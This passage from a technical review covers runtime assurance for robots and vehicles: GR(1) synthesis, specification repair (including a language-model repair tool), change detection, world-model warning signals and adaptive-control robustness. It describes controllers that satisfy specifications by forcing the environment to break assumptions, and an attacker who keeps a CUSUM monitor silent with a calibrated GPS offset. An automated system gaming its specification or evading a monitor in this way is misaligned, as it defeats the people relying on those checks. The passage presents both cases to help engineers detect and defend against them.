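where each a is something the environment must keep doing and each g something the system must keep achieving. The running time of GR(1) synthesis grows only polynomially with the number of states in the game. But each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so a workspace with 37 variables can have up to 137 billion.

### Why one closed door cancels the guarantees

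Suppose a robot carries parcels between a storeroom and a workshop, which a single door connects. It has three guarantees:

- □◇storeroom and □◇workshop: it keeps returning to each room.
- □(doorway → open): it is in the doorway only when the door is open.

No controller can meet all three without an assumption, because the environment could keep the door shut forever. The designer therefore assumes □open, and the tool produces a controller that drives back and forth.

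If someone closes the door for a few seconds, the assumption □open is false for the whole run, even after the door reopens. An implication with a false left side is true whatever is on the right, so the robot has already satisfied its specification and may wait, park forever or drive into the door. The doorway guarantee does not prevent this, because it restricts the robot only when the door is closed, and the specification assumes that the door is never closed.

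The specification doesn't require the synthesis tool to choose a sensible response after an assumption is violated. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that a tool looking for a small circuit can save space by ignoring all requests after a violation. They also give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If that assumption fails, the controller could stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification.

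GR(1) tools usually apply a stricter rule, under which the system must obey its step-by-step guarantees until the environment breaks one of its own step-by-step assumptions. The robot therefore cannot break its guarantees before the door closes, even if it can predict that the door will close. Once the door has closed, the rule no longer requires the robot to obey those guarantees.

### Tolerating a limited number of violations

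The least ambitious remedy is to design a controller that tolerates brief violations of the assumptions, or glitches. Bloem and colleagues describe a method that Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu published in 2014 for synthesising k-resilient controllers. Such a controller keeps its guarantees as long as no more than k violations occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. Tolerating violations of one assumption may make it impossible to tolerate violations of another. In that case, the tool lists the best available combinations and the designer chooses one.

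*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a delivery robot on a grid that must eventually visit a goal region whenever it receives a signal and must never hit an obstacle. The specification assumes the robot's position changes as commanded. An automated analysis found that a controller could tolerate five violations of this assumption. After the designer added another guarantee, the number fell to one, as expected, because the goal region is only one cell away from the obstacle.

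A k-resilient controller tolerates glitches by planning for them in advance, for example by keeping its distance from an obstacle. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) describes a less demanding approach, which leaves normal behaviour unchanged and adds recovery moves wherever possible. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) instead requires the system to return to normal with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation.

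Tolerance works well for sensor glitches and doors that swing shut for a moment. But if the parcel robot can tolerate a closed door for only five steps, it has no guarantee when the door stays closed longer.

### Tiers of assumptions and goals

Another remedy is to prepare several specifications in advance, as D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues propose in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2014). The top tier combines the strongest assumptions with the most ambitious goal. When an observation breaks those assumptions, the system drops to a tier that assumes less and usually aims for less. The parcel robot could have these tiers:

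| Tier | Assumption about the door | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It is always open | Deliver without waiting |
| 2 | It always reopens eventually | Deliver, however long it takes |
| 1 | None | Never enter a closed doorway |

The tiers have to be solved together. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that should cross a row of three cells, unscratched if possible. In the top tier, walking and running always succeed. In the middle tier, they succeed but may scratch the robot. In the bottom tier, walking may be impossible and running may break the robot. A planner that considered only the top tier would have no reason to prefer walking. Trying to walk first is better because it works as well as running if the top tier is right and does not break the robot if the bottom tier is right.

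The tool does all the synthesis at design time, so the system can change tiers quickly. Designers must think of the tiers in advance, as with a bank of candidate models, but each tier also has its own goal, so the system can give up part of its task and keep the rest. A bottom tier without assumptions always applies, though it may guarantee very little.

### Repairing the specification after a violation

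The most ambitious remedy is to wait for the violation and use it to correct the specification. Georgescu and colleagues start from a specification with assumptions A and guarantees G, and a recorded sequence of events that violates A. A repair consists of new assumptions A′ and new guarantees G′ that meet four conditions:

1. The recorded events satisfy A′.
2. A′ is weaker than A, so it still allows everything that A allowed.
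3. G′ is no stronger than G.
4. The new specification is realisable.

A repair that leaves the specification empty, with no assumptions and no guarantees, always meets these conditions. The recorded events cannot violate an empty set of assumptions, and every controller meets an empty set of guarantees, including one that drives the parcel robot into the door. Removing guarantees can only make a specification easier to realise, so a search that stops at the first realisable result may move towards the empty specification. Some rule about quality has to exclude it.

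Georgescu and colleagues therefore rank repairs, preferring stronger guarantees when the assumptions are the same and stronger assumptions when the guarantees are the same. The second preference is unusual because engineers normally want a controller to work under the weakest possible assumptions.

Their reason is that a single violation is little evidence of what else may happen. Suppose the two rooms had two doors, both assumed always open, and the first closed briefly. If the repair dropped all assumptions about the first door, deliveries could still go through the second. But if the second door then closed briefly and were handled the same way, the specification would allow both doors to stay shut forever, and no controller could deliver. Deliveries would have remained possible if each repair had assumed that the closed door would reopen. However, stronger assumptions are more likely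 to fail again, and each failure requires another repair.

Georgescu and colleagues' software weakens individual formulas instead of deleting them. It can add a condition under which a rule applies, add an alternative way to satisfy the rule, or change "immediately" to "eventually". If weakening the assumptions leaves the specification unrealisable, a synthesis tool finds a strategy that would let the environment win. The software then weakens the guarantees until they permit the moves in that strategy, and repeats the process until the system can win.

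One test case is a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in this case they do. Repairing the specification by deleting formulas produces either a pump that always runs or one that never runs. A finer repair keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane.

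In all five test cases, the software found a repair that ranked above every deletion-based repair, but it had to examine many candidates in the harder cases.

| Test case | Unrealisable candidates | Realisable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | 21 |
| Traffic, updated version | 0 | 21 |
| Traffic, single version | 9 | 3 |
| Bus arbiter | 285 | 546 |
| Mine pump | 809 | 3,762 |

These are small textbook specifications, and the one for the mine pump has only three yes-or-no variables. Georgescu and colleagues say the search is too slow to use at runtime, and that engineers would have to predict likely failures and compute the repairs beforehand. In practice, the system would again rely on a set of prepared tiers.

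Changing "always" to "eventually" also produces an assumption that no runtime monitor can show to be false. If the parcel robot's assumption becomes □◇open, the robot waits at a closed door and keeps all three guarantees. A closed door never disproves the assumption, because it might still open later, so if somebody has locked it for good, the robot will wait forever without an alarm. A time limit, such as a door that reopens within a minute, would make the assumption checkable again but would require extra variables for the clock.

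### A language model that proposes repairs

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims to make repair fast enough for runtime by using a large language model to propose repairs and a formal tool to check them. It relaxes the violated assumption just enough to allow what happened, and searches for new robot skills that make the original task achievable again without weakening the guarantees.

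In one example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The specification forbids an empty cup in one part of the room and assumes that the cup can change between full and empty only while it is on a table. The cup then becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that part of the room. A workable repair is a skill that takes the robot back the way it came, so it can put the cup down and wait for a refill.

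INPROVF works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the language model translates the symbolic description of the workspace and the controller's behaviour into plain English.
2. After a violation, the model receives this description, the task and the broken assumption, and proposes new skills. Each skill has a starting condition, an end condition and possibly intermediate states.
3. A program checks the syntax, and the synthesis tool Slugs checks whether the specification is realisable with the new skills.
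4. If a check fails, a program turns the reason into a short message, for example that a skill would drive the robot into a region where a cone is standing. The model then tries again, up to a limit of five rounds.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 12 violations in four simulated workspaces, with three runs for each violation.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 97.22% (35 of 36) |
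| Without feedback from the formal analysis | 72.22% (26 of 36) |
| Without the translation into English | 55.56% (20 of 36) |

In the smallest workspace with a reported comparison, which had 37 variables, the method took 92 seconds on average and an earlier, purely formal method took 144. In the larger workspaces, with 64 to 79 variables, the formal method never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. When allowed to continue past the limit on one violation, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

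This is a sensible division of labour, because a bad guess from the language model wastes time but is accepted as a repair only if it passes the check. The speed comparison is less conclusive. Meng and colleagues point out that the language model ran on heavily optimised graphics processors, while the formal method ran as unoptimised code on an ordinary processor. They also had no standard benchmark, so they wrote the 12 violations themselves.

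### How long the system can wait

A robot holding a cup can stand still for 92 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel more than 1.8 km in that time, and the car on the wet road has about two seconds before it hits the obstacle. Repair therefore requires a safe way to wait, which a verified fallback provides. Repair is better suited to deciding what a stopped robot should do next than to preventing the accident. Even then, the new controller has to replace the old one while the system is running, which adds risks.

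Faster language models would shorten only part of the delay. INPROVF used o1-preview, from September 2024, and current models are far more capable. But synthesising the original controller for the enlarged factory took 90 seconds without the language model, which suggests that formal checking would remain slow in large workspaces.

### What the yes-or-no variables leave out

GR(1) synthesis works on a discrete abstraction, which describes the world with facts such as "the door is open" and "the robot is in the storeroom". A repair can use only these facts. If a box blocks the open doorway and the abstraction has no variable for boxes, the robot observes an open door and a failed movement, which no rewritten assumption about the door can explain. A continuous quantity, such as braking distance on a wet road, can appear in the specification only if the designer has divided it into discrete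 levels.

The check on a new skill has the same limit. Slugs can show that the task is achievable if a skill takes the robot from one region to another, but not that the real arm or wheels can perform that skill.

*REAFFIRM* (Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that repairs models with continuous motion. One of its test cases is a cruise control that averages speed readings from GPS and wheel sensors. The designers assumed the GPS reading was off by at most 0.05. An attacker who sends false GPS signals can make it off by up to 50, and the car then gets too close to the one ahead.

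The designer writes a short script that describes the form of the repair. Here, the script copies every mode of the controller, removes GPS from the copies, and makes the controller switch to them when the two speed readings differ by more than a threshold θ. The tool then searches for a suitable θ. On a laptop, editing the model took 2 seconds, and the search took 88 seconds and found a θ of about 7.1. The result depends heavily on the designer's choices. Another script kept both sensors and had the tool search for a safe weight for GPS. The tool found none between 0.2 and 0.8, but found one at 0.15 when the designer widened the range.

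In a later version of the work, Nguyen and colleagues also used the tool to find the condition for switching from a complex controller to a safe one in a Simplex system.

Reaffirm accepts a repair when it searches for a simulated run that violates the safety requirement and finds none. This is much weaker than a proof, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. In the cruise-control test, the false GPS error was a random constant, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who increases the error gradually. Fulton and Platzer's model updates do preserve a proof about continuous motion, but they are mostly made at design time.

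### Winning by blocking the environment

A controller can satisfy Ass → Gua by making the assumptions false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

The parcel robot could do the same with an automatic door that stays shut while anything is leaning against it. Suppose the specification includes this fact and also assumes □◇open. If the robot parks against the closed door, the door can never open, so □◇open is false and the robot satisfies its specification without delivering anything. The stricter GR(1) rule does not prevent this, because the robot breaks none of its step-by-step guarantees.

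Engineers can test for this loophole before synthesis. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that replaces all the system's guarantees with a single impossible goal. If the system can still win, it must do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption.

The loophole is a particular danger for automatic repair, because the software searches many specifications for a realisable one, and a loophole makes a specification realisable. Suppose a repair tool replaced □open with □(doorway → open), the assumption that the door is open whenever the robot is in the doorway. This assumption is identical to the robot's own guarantee about the doorway, although it fits the observed closure and looks modest. If the door stayed shut, the robot could satisfy the implication only by driving into the doorway, which would break both the assumption and the guarantee.

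Georgescu and colleagues suggest an assumption of this form for their bus arbiter, a circuit that shares a data connection between two devices. The arbiter must not grant access while a third party has locked the connection, so they suggest assuming that the connection is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. They also suggest the safer assumption that the connection is unlocked again and again. They rank assumptions only by logical strength, so the loophole does not lower an assumption's rank.

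Their mine pump result raises a similar question. They report that the learned repair keeps guarantees equivalent to the original ones, but those guarantees require the pump to be both on and off when high water and methane occur together. A realisable repair can keep both guarantees only if its new assumption depends in some way on what the controller does with the pump, so an engineer should check the repair for blocking before using it.

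A controller can also fail without blocking anything, by entering a cycle from which it can never reach its goal. Conner and colleagues synthesised controllers for a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. With some ways of writing the assumptions about retrying failed actions, the specification was realisable but the controller could enter such a cycle. Their software therefore checks each finished controller for these cycles and does not install one that has them. INPROVF has no comparable check and accepts a repair as soon as Slugs finds it realisable.

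## Can the error be noticed in time?

Fallbacks, banks of candidate models, confidence estimates and repair tools all wait for an observation that does not fit the current model. By the time it arrives, the system has used up some of the room it had for a safe response. The requirement amounts to a time budget:

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_violation

The right-hand side is the time until the system would leave the safe set if it carried on as before. The left-hand side is the sum of the detection delay, the time the software and actuators need to change over, and the part of the available time that the recovery manoeuvre uses.

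Suppose a car reaches a wet stretch of road at 20 m/s with a stopped obstacle 80 m ahead. Full braking on the wet road takes 50 m, so the car must start slowing within 30 m, which it covers in 1.5 s. If the brakes need 0.3 s to respond, the car has 1.2 s to detect the error.

The detection delay starts when the error first affects a measurement, which may be long after the model became wrong. The car's braking model is wrong as soon as the road is wet, but its speed readings fit the model until it brakes hard. To detect the error while cruising, the car needs another measurement that depends on grip, such as the slight slip between its driven wheels and the road.

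### Delay against false alarms

Suppose the slip readings vary randomly around the model's prediction, and their average rises by one standard deviation on the wet road. One high reading is then weak evidence that the road is wet, because noise often produces readings that high on a dry road too.

Walter Shewhart, who worked on industrial quality control in the 1920s, proposed raising an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this rule ignores earlier readings and can be very slow to detect small changes. With a limit of 3.72 standard deviations, the car would have a false alarm about once in 10,000 readings. It would need about 300 readings on average to detect the wet road, or 15 s at 20 readings a second.

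The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence from many readings. It keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and changes with each reading x:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)))

Here f₀ is the probability density of the readings when the model is right, and f₁ is the density after the change. The test raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. For a normally distributed reading whose average shifts from 0 to 1 standard deviation, the logarithm is x − ½. Each reading therefore lowers W by ½ on average on the dry road, though never below zero, and raises it by ½ on average on the wet road.

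This average rise is the information per reading, I. The delay is roughly h/I, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) also states, and the average number of readings between false alarms is at least e^h. With h = 9.2, the car needs about 18 readings to notice the error, which take 0.9 s, and it travels 18 m in that time. False alarms are at least about 9,900 readings, or 8 minutes, apart on average. A standard approximation puts the true average nearer to an hour, but even one false alarm an hour is too many for a car that brakes hard at every alarm.

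A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer at a modest cost in delay:

| Guaranteed average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Average delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 9.2 | 0.9 s | 18 m |
| 100 hours | 15.8 | 1.6 s | 32 m |
| 10,000 hours | 20.4 | 2.0 s | 41 m |

Going from the top row to the bottom cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of about 70,000 and slightly more than doubles the delay. That trade is usually a good one, but only the top row's average delay, 0.9 s, is within the 1.2 s that the car has. The delay varies with the noise, and even in that row it would exceed 1.2 s about one time in five. A designer with a hard deadline therefore has to consider the slow cases as well as the average.

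A better test would not shorten the delay much. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound for any test whose false alarms are on average at least γ readings apart. When γ is large, the test's average delay in the worst case is at least about log γ / I, which CUSUM achieves. The remaining way to shorten the delay is to collect more information per second. Two equally good slip sensors with independent noise would halve it. A shift of only half a standard deviation carries a quarter of the information, so even a test designed for it would take about 3.7 s at h = 9.2.

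CUSUM also requires the designer to specify f₁, but designers usually don't know in advance exactly how the readings will change. If the car's test is designed for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is 0.4 standard deviations, the total still falls by 0.1 per reading on average. The test then raises an alarm only after a run of unusually high noise.

Some newer monitors need neither density. They repeatedly bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed and raise an alarm once the winnings are large enough. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) tested such monitors on photographs that became corrupted partway through the sequence. In one setting, when the change came late, an earlier method took a median of 245 rounds to detect it, and the new method took 51. At 20 images a second, 51 rounds would still take about 2.5 s.

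### What sensor noise does to a provably correct monitor

The basic ModelPlex monitor checks whether the change between two successive measurements is consistent with the model. Mitsch and Platzer extended this check in 2018 to systems with inexact sensors and actuators. The main difficulty is that sensors may be unable to measure the variables that determine whether the model is accurate. A car's software can record how much braking it commanded, but it can't directly measure how much the tyres delivered, so the monitor has to infer that from the change in speed.

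The monitor therefore has to accept a step if any permitted combination of true values could have produced it. Suppose the model allows full braking to slow the car at 7 to 9 m/s², and each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s. In a tenth of a second, the car should lose 0.7 to 0.9 m/s. Errors in the two readings can add or subtract up to 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to accept any measured loss from 0.5 to 1.1 m/s. On the wet road, the true loss is 0.4 m/s and the measured loss can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s, so the violation passes the check whenever the measured loss is at least 0.5 m/s.

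Noise also changes what a passed check implies. Safety depends on the true state, so the safety condition has to hold for every true state that fits the readings. If the distance sensor can be off by 1 m, the controller has to treat a measured gap of 30 m as 29 m. With less accurate sensors, the controller has to tolerate more deviation and keep a larger margin.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove that when the physical motion fails its check, the system would have stayed inside the invariant if the fallback had taken over at the last sample that passed. The alarm comes one cycle after that sample, by which time a car at 20 m/s with a 0.1 s cycle has travelled another 2 m. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model again once the fallback is in control, but a car on a wet road keeps deviating from the model.

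Designers without equations for their plant can derive rules from recorded runs, but noise causes trouble there too. *CoMID* (Qin, Xie et al., 2018) gives the example of a walking robot that raises an arm to keep its balance. If the arm angle was 48, 52 and 55 in three safe runs, a tool may infer that it must not exceed 55. This rule may be too loose for one floor and too strict for another, and noise in the robot's foot pressure sensor can cause the robot to violate it even on a good floor.

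Their remedy is to group the runs by situation, derive many rules from different samples of each group, and base the alarm on the share of rules that fail. On two drones and a humanoid robot, this method detected 5.7–28.2% more of the abnormal states than two earlier tools and reduced false alarms by 6.8–37.6%. In field tests, the alarms raised the task completion rate by 15.3–31.7%.

### Ruling out a model despite the noise

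A monitor that checks each step separately can miss a small, steady error forever. In the water tank with the faulty valve, for example, the level rises by an extra 0.1 per cycle. If the level sensor can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the monitor has to tolerate a discrepancy of 0.2 between two readings. When the sensor is accurate, each step is only 0.1 too high, so it passes the check while the tank gradually fills.

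Over a longer window, the extra water accumulates but the possible sensor error does not. After three cycles with accurate readings, the level is 0.3 higher than the model predicts from the starting level, which no permitted sensor error can explain.

Control engineers call this test model invalidation. It checks whether noise within assumed limits, over a whole window of readings, could make the model produce the observed data. If not, the model is false, so the test raises no false alarms as long as those limits are correct. Farshad Harirchi and Necmiye Ozay developed a version for plants that switch between several modes of motion. They express the test as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a standard solver determines whether a solution exists.

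Harirchi and Ozay also ask how long the window has to be. Given a normal and a faulty model, they look for a number of steps T after which no behaviour of the faulty plant could be mistaken for normal. For the tank, sensor errors can mask 0.2 of the extra water in the worst case, and the normal model allows for another 0.2. The fault adds 0.1 per cycle, so the extra water exceeds 0.4 after five cycles. T is therefore 5, and the monitor can safely discard older readings. By then the fault has raised the level by 0.5, so the controller has to keep the level more than 0.5 below the maximum.

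A finite window length T does not always exist. While the car brakes only gently, no window is long enough to tell the dry-road and wet-road models apart. Under full braking, the models predict decelerations of 8 and 4 m/s², so their predicted speeds move apart by 0.4 m/s every tenth of a second. If speed readings can be off by 0.1 m/s, a window of 0.15 s is enough.

Invalidation is also weak against a small constant offset. Suppose the noise on the wheel-slip readings can reach three standard deviations in either direction. A shift of one standard deviation then leaves most readings inside the permitted range, and there is no T by which detection is certain. CUSUM would detect the same shift in about 18 readings on average, because it uses the fact that noise rarely stays high for long, but the designer has to accept occasional false alarms and know how the noise is distributed. CUSUM is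 therefore the better choice for a slight permanent shift, while invalidation is better for a fault that accumulates, like the extra water in the tank, because it guarantees a deadline for detection.

### Wrong physics, a broken sensor or an attack

A residual shows that a prediction and a reading disagree, but not which is wrong. Suppose the car brakes hard and its speed sensor reports 0.4 m/s more than the model predicts. The road may be wet, the sensor may be faulty, or an attacker may be sending a false signal. On a wet road, the car should use the sensor's reading and keep a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. In the other two cases, it should ignore the sensor. An attacker may even be trying to make the fallback stop the car.

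An independent sensor can help locate the error. If a radar also shows the car slowing less than the model predicts, the braking model is probably wrong. If the radar matches the model's prediction, the problem is probably in the speed sensor. This comparison does not distinguish a fault from an attack. *Towards Safe World Models* treats that distinction as necessary for attributing a failure. It also matters for the response, because an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to the monitor.

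An attacker who knows the test can stay below its threshold. Suppose the car runs CUSUM on its GPS position, with a noise level of 1 m, tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The attacker always reports a position half a metre behind the predicted one. Each reading then adds ½ − ½ = 0 to the total, which stays at zero, so the test never raises an alarm, even with a tighter threshold. If the car corrects its estimated position by a tenth of each residual, as a simple filter might, every reading moves the estimate back by 5 cm. At 20 readings a second, after 10 s the estimate puts the car 10 m further from the obstacle than it really is.

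Accidental causes are easier to tell apart because each tends to leave its own pattern. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) ran two statistical monitors in parallel on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Together they distinguished a degraded sensor from a new environment, and they raised no alarms when nothing had changed. An earlier method also gave the right diagnosis every time but took longer. The test covered only these two causes, and neither involved an attacker.

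The total size of a residual can be misleading. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan with a world model and whose motors distort every command, for example by rotating its direction or weakening it. A weak motor moves the robot less, and smaller movements are easier to predict, so the prediction error can fall even though the robot is faulty.

ACTUS uses the direction of the prediction error instead of its size. It calculates how the prediction would change if the motors rotated, stretched or weakened the command, and measures how much of the error points in those directions. It discards the rest of the error, which no such distortion could produce. The calculation also estimates the distortion, so the robot can issue a command that compensates for it.

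This correction raised the success rate from 65.0% to 86.2% in one simulated task and from 37.8% to 43.2% in a harder one. On a real arm, the method identified an offset in the base joint that none of the joint sensors registered, and reduced the arm's reach error from 36 mm to 3–5 mm. These results are strong evidence that a residual can be used to identify its cause when the designer knows which causes to look for. The method might miss a slippery table or attribute its effects to the motors, because a slippery table does not distort the commands.

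ACTUS also cannot detect some small motor faults within a session, however many runs the robot makes. The world model's errors vary from one recording session to the next, and some of them look exactly like a motor fault, so a real fault smaller than this variation cannot be detected. A reference run in the same session, with the motors known to be working, removes the problem.

### Learned warning signals

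Researchers have tried three main warning signals for learned components: disagreement within an ensemble of networks, a world model's prediction error, and an out-of-distribution score, which measures how much the current input differs from the training data.

An out-of-distribution score has the best chance of giving an early warning, because a camera can detect fog or standing water before the car brakes, while the speed residual is still zero. But the score does not identify the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists a blurred camera, heavier rain than the designers expected and gaps in the training data as possible reasons for an unfamiliar input. A score based on the image would also not respond to a change that doesn't alter the image, such as a road that is slippery without looking wet.

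Ensembles are popular because a planner can check how much their predictions differ before it acts. The predictions differed no more in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone than elsewhere, and two other papers help to explain why.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model in four simulated movement tasks. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead without new observations and measured how much five networks disagreed. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predicted motion had drifted towards states common in the training data, where the networks agree. The predicted rewards were also too high, which could lead a planner to favour these false predictions.

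Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so the informative result is how quickly the disagreement faded, not that it started high. When the model received new observations at each step, its initially large errors shrank instead, so the problem is mainly in using disagreement to judge long imagined futures.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement among three networks' predictions responds when the physics changes during a run. The networks predict each next step from the last three camera frames as a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The results table compares 200 runs with and without each change, and a value of 2 means the quantity doubled.

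| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | World model's prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block starts to slide on a slippery surface | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between robot and block rises | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove, in the step where it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery surface, the predictions became much worse while the networks agreed more. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs in which nothing had changed. A change in the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

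Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks' failure to use the block's motion. When they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, the predictions barely changed. The training data contained only one level of friction, so training did not require the networks to infer friction from the motion. Adding more varied networks is unlikely to help, because none of them would use the motion either. The experiment used only three networks and one task, but the original developers' trained network did not use the motion either.

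Prediction error reacted to all three changes in the table, but neither signal reacted when the robot's arm became sluggish. Prediction error also reacts only after a change has happened, so the shove had already moved the block by the time the error rose.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They trained a world model only on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The model predicts a range of possible next states, and the width of this range gives an uncertainty score without an ensemble. They set each alarm threshold with conformal prediction on successful runs and classified 7 successful and 9 failed runs. The table shows the share of runs each score classified correctly, averaged over 32 random splits of the calibration data.

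| Score | Successful runs | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| How improbable the input is among normal data | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Error in compressing and reconstructing the input | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better than prediction error because a prediction can be right by luck in an unfamiliar situation. With 16 test runs, the order of the top three scores is not reliable, since they differ by about four percentage points and each varied by more than six between splits. The gap between these three and the last score is large enough to take seriously.

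The main failure in this test was a dropped cable, which can follow unusual movements that the world model has never encountered. That favours any score that reacts to unfamiliar inputs. But Ward and colleagues also reduced the friction in the block-pushing task, and their uncertainty score generally rose, which seems to contradict Khan and Šiljak. The results may differ because Ward and colleagues judged each run by its highest smoothed score. Over a whole run, a sliding block has time to reach unusual positions, which are unfamiliar inputs even if the networks never detect the change in friction.

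A score for a whole run does not show whether the alarm would have come in time, and Ward and colleagues do not report how long detection took. In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, which is encouraging. But it also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts were rare in the training data.

Computing time adds to the delay. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires a runtime signal to arrive within one control period, and *Foresight* (2026), which describes another failure detector for robot arms, says the computing demands and latency of large world models are an obstacle in fast tasks. Some detectors also wait by design. The one in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) averages the prediction error over several future steps, so it can calculate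 the score only after those steps have happened.

Ward and colleagues consider 9 scores a second fast enough, which is reasonable for their cable-handling robot, and all the methods they compared exceeded that rate. But at 9 readings a second, the car on the wet road would take 2 s to collect the 18 it needs to detect the change, and it would travel 40 m in that time.

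## What if none of the available models is right?

Detecting an error in time does not help much if every model the system could turn to is also wrong. Fulton and Platzer's safety proof for model update learning, for instance, assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate from the start. Control engineers learned what can happen without that assumption from their work on adaptive control. An adaptive controller continuously tunes its parameters while the plant runs. In effect, it chooses from infinitely many candidates, one for each setting, but all of them have the same form. By 1980, engineers had proved that such controllers were stable. Within two years, a group at MIT showed that a small, fast effect missing from the model could make them unstable.

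### How an adaptive controller tunes itself

Suppose a plant's output y responds to an input u as

dy/dt = −ay + bu

The designer knows that b is positive, but does not know the value of a or b. The output should follow a command r in the same way as a chosen reference model:

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r

The controller applies u = k_r r + k_y y and must find good values for the gains k_r and k_y. If a = 1 and b = 2, the right gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, because −y + 2(1.5r − y) equals −3y + 3r.

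Without a and b, the controller cannot calculate these values. It adjusts the gains according to the tracking error e = y − y_M instead:

dk_r/dt = −γre and dk_y/dt = −γye

where γ sets the speed of learning. If r = 2, y = 1.5 and y_M = 1, the output is 0.5 too high. With γ = 1, k_r then falls at a rate of 1 per second and k_y at 0.75 per second, and both changes reduce u.

The stability proof combines the tracking error with the distances Δ_r and Δ_y of the gains from their right values:

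V = e²/2 + (Δ_r² + Δ_y²)/γ

The update law cancels the terms containing Δ_r and Δ_y, which leaves dV/dt = −3e². Since V never increases, the error and the gains stay bounded, and the error tends to zero for any bounded command.

When the command is constant, the gains may still settle on the wrong values, because any stable pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y tracks it perfectly.

Extending this argument to larger plants took years. Three groups published proofs in June 1980, including one by Morse, who later developed supervisory control. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) object that all these proofs make the very restrictive assumption that the designer knows the plant's relative degree. This is the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears in the equation,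 and it is 1 in the example. Valavani had co-written one of the 1980 proofs, so she was also criticising her own work.

Knowing the relative degree lets the designer meet a condition called positive realness, under which the output never lags a sinusoidal input by more than a quarter of a cycle. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small, fast effects that the model omits can violate this condition.

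### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues used the plant above, with a = 1 and b = 2, but put a fast element between the controller and the plant, as a real actuator might:

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u
dy/dt = −y + 2v

For slow signals, v follows u with a delay of about 0.13 s, while the plant takes about a second to respond. A designer could reasonably leave this element out of the model, and with fixed gains of 1.5 and −1 the element does no harm. But it raises the relative degree from 1 to 3. In the simple model, the system is stable for every k_y below 0.5, but the real plant becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17, where it starts to oscillate at 16.1 rad/s (2.6 Hz).

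The table shows their main simulations with this plant. The disturbance adds to the measured output, as sensor noise would.

| Command r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |

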